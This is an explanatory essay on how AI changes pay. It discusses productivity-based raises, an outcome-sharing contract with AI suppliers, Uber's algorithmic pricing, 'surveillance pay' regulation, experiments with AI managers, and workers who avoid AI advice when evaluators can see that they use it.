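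Rytis Lauris, the chief executive, admits that measuring the effect of AI is "honestly really difficult". It is especially hard for product managers, because engineers carry out their plans. A manager can spot padding that a count of queries wouldn't show, but may be reluctant to disappoint people. When half the staff qualify in the first quarter, an outsider can't tell whether AI is helping a lot or the standard is easy to meet.

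Unlike a bonus, the raise is permanent. Someone on $4,000 a month who gets 3 per cent for automating invoices earns $120 more every month, whether or not they have another good idea. Their time wage has gone up while they have less work to do, which gives the employer more reason to replace them. The finance staff are much like workers who train their replacement, and a raise of 2 to 4 per cent would not make up for losing the job. Lauris has told employees that their jobs will disappear in their present form and that they must adapt or lose them.

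Coalition Technologies, a marketing and web-design agency in Los Angeles, requires proof that AI has improved the work before it pays a bonus. According to Human Resources Director's *Before rewarding AI use, this company had to prove it worked first* (2026), the agency compares each result with 16 years of performance data for the same position. Its president, Jordan Brannon, gives the example of a task that AI cuts from nine hours to three. If each member of a 35-person team does the task once a month, AI saves 210 hours a month, and the bonus depends on that saving.

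The old records show how long the task used to take, but not how long it would take today without AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. When they compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from a developer's own use of AI was only 1.46 times. At $50 per pull request, a company that compares only before and after would pay $1,155 a month for the full increase, while the smaller increase is worth about $490. Some of the difference may also be due to AI, for example if better tools reached everyone at once.

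Coalition's benchmark also goes out of date as people improve. If three hours becomes the normal time for the task, the next bonus will be measured from three hours. An employee who expects this has a reason to hold back a second idea until the first has paid off, as in the ratchet effect.

### Dividing the value with the AI's supplier

Neither company's scheme gives the AI supplier a share of the result. Suppliers commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text, so they earn more when a task takes more text. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract called OutcomeShare that pays only for work that passes an independent check. The supplier and the employee who supervises the AI each get a share of the verified value, and the employer keeps the rest.

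The employee also pays a fine for approving faulty work. The fine is set so that

chance that an audit catches the fault × fine = damage from the fault

If a fault does $50 of damage and audits catch one fault in four, the fine has to be $200 for a faulty item to cost the employee $50 on average. With a bonus of $10 for a correct item, it pays to submit work only if the chance that it is right is at least five in six, or about 83 per cent. Raising the bonus to $20 lowers this threshold to about 71 per cent, so a larger bonus can let more faults through.

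Xu and colleagues simulated a week's work under different arrangements. The AI supplier's figures are revenue before the cost of computing.

| AI use and contract | Correct items | Faulty items | Supplier | Employer | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, paid by the token | 9.8 | 15.6 | $2 | −$5,429 | $2,400 |
| Economical use, paid by the token | 38.3 | 61.3 | $3 | −$14,746 | $2,400 |
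| Economical use, OutcomeShare | 19.4 | 2.9 | $535 | $275 | $3,443 |

All three parties do better under OutcomeShare than under either token contract. The employee screens out about 95 per cent of the faulty items, but also holds back half of the correct ones.

AI models played all the workers, and the researchers told them whether to use AI heavily or economically instead of letting the contract influence them. The employer's $275 profit depends on the assumed value of a task, and its margin of error includes losses. The scheme also needs fines that people can afford and employers can legally collect. Without such fines, motivating people to check for AI errors gets more expensive as those errors become rarer, which is the incentive collapse problem.

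OutcomeShare fixes the supplier's and the employee's shares in advance, at levels meant to leave nobody worse off than before, rather than measuring how much each contributed. The scheme might not protect the employee's job for long, because it works best when the employer can check work cheaply and accurately, and such an employer has less need for an employee whose main task is checking.

### Pay set job by job

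In ride-hailing and food delivery, software records every job and sets the pay for it. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) audits Uber drivers' pay in Britain before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the price and pay for each trip. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent. On some trips it was more than half, and the highest shares were concentrated among the more expensive trips.

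A driver on a £20 trip gets £15 if Uber takes 25 per cent, £14.20 if it takes 29 and £10 if it takes 50. Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell, and in some months they spent more time waiting for trips than making them. A driver who earns £20 an hour on trips but waits for half the time earns £10 an hour overall.

Pay also became much harder to predict. When every trip has its own rate, drivers can no longer use years of experience to judge what they are likely to earn in an evening. The fall in hourly pay could have other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out.

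Software that sets a separate rate for each job could also apply the ratchet effect to individual workers. A driver who accepts a low offer shows that they will work for less, and the software could then lower the next offer. The audit's figures on fares and pay do not establish that Uber does this.

The larger the company's share of the fare, the longer it would also take to gain from a driverless car, because it pays the driver less. Low piece rates protect factory jobs from automation in the same way. If a driverless car could make the £20 trip for £12, it would save the company £3 when the driver gets £15, but cost it £2 more when the driver gets £10.

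Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* calls this kind of pay-setting "surveillance pay" and argues that it is spreading beyond apps. Its audit of 500 companies that sell AI systems for managing labour suggests that employers in health care, customer service, logistics and retail now use such systems. But because the audit covers vendors, it is better evidence of what employers can buy than of how many workers they pay this way.

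In most workplaces, no single program sets pay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026). Time clocks, schedules and monitoring tools feed data into payroll software, and the software's settings can change what someone earns without anyone noticing. For example, if the software automatically deducted half an hour for lunch from every shift, a nurse on $40 an hour who worked through lunch ten times a month would lose $200 that month.

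The memo recommends that American states regulate payroll and timekeeping systems, because these hold the official record of what people earn. Employers would have to record which data the software used, what rule it applied, what it changed and who approved the change. States would restrict high-risk data that has nothing to do with the job, such as reliability scores bought from data brokers. Workers would get notice of how the system sets their pay, an explanation of its decisions and a way to correct mistakes.

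These rules would help the nurse prove that the software was wrong. They would help the driver less, because Uber could disclose that it was keeping £10 of a £20 fare and continue to do so. Raising the driver's pay would require a legal minimum, more bargaining power or a competitor that paid more.

### When an AI is the manager

Workers may object less to low pay when software decides it. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents accordingly. The researchers assigned the managers at random.

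| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 46% | 29 cents |
| A person with advice from the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on people's ratings of game videos | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than human managers did, but its workers considered their treatment just as fair on average, and their motivation showed no clear drop. The other AI paid about 60 per cent less, and both fairness ratings and motivation fell. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, but that there is a limit to what they will accept.

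The finding about motivation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Motivation was lower under both AIs than under a person. The drop under the rule-based AI was about half the drop under the other AI, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true drop could be just as large. The players were mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes and could not talk to each other. People who depend on a job for their rent would have more reason to compare their pay and complain.

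The experiment also shows a limit to what better data can do. The rule-based AI rated players by how quickly they progressed, but speed alone doesn't determine where "intermediate" ends and "advanced" begins. Someone has to choose that boundary, and the choice determines the pay.

### Workers who avoid AI when others can see

Recording more about how people work can also make the work worse. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and the best performers, chosen partly on an evaluator's ratings, had a chance to do it again for $20.

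In one randomly chosen group, the evaluator saw only how accurate each worker was. In another, the evaluator also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in the second group switched in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent in the first group, and their accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent. All of them knew that the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in another session with the same AI. In a third group, Almog told workers that the evaluator had heard about their strong record on the site, but this did not make them more willing to use the AI.

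Their worry was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, the raters marked people down for using AI, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner. Following the AI's advice three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Other results suggest that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement more than looking lazy or unskilled.

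Holmström's informativeness principle, which favours such extra measures, assumes that the employer uses them well. Here, workers ignored some good advice because the evaluators had information they might hold against anyone who followed it. The work would have been better if the employer had looked only at accuracy.

Paying for each correct answer would help only a little. At 10 cents an image, a worker would lose 27 cents per 100 images from the drop in accuracy, a small loss for a better chance at a $20 job. The employer could hide the record of AI use from evaluators at no cost, though this is harder where the employer also needs that record to find mistakes or control spending on AI.
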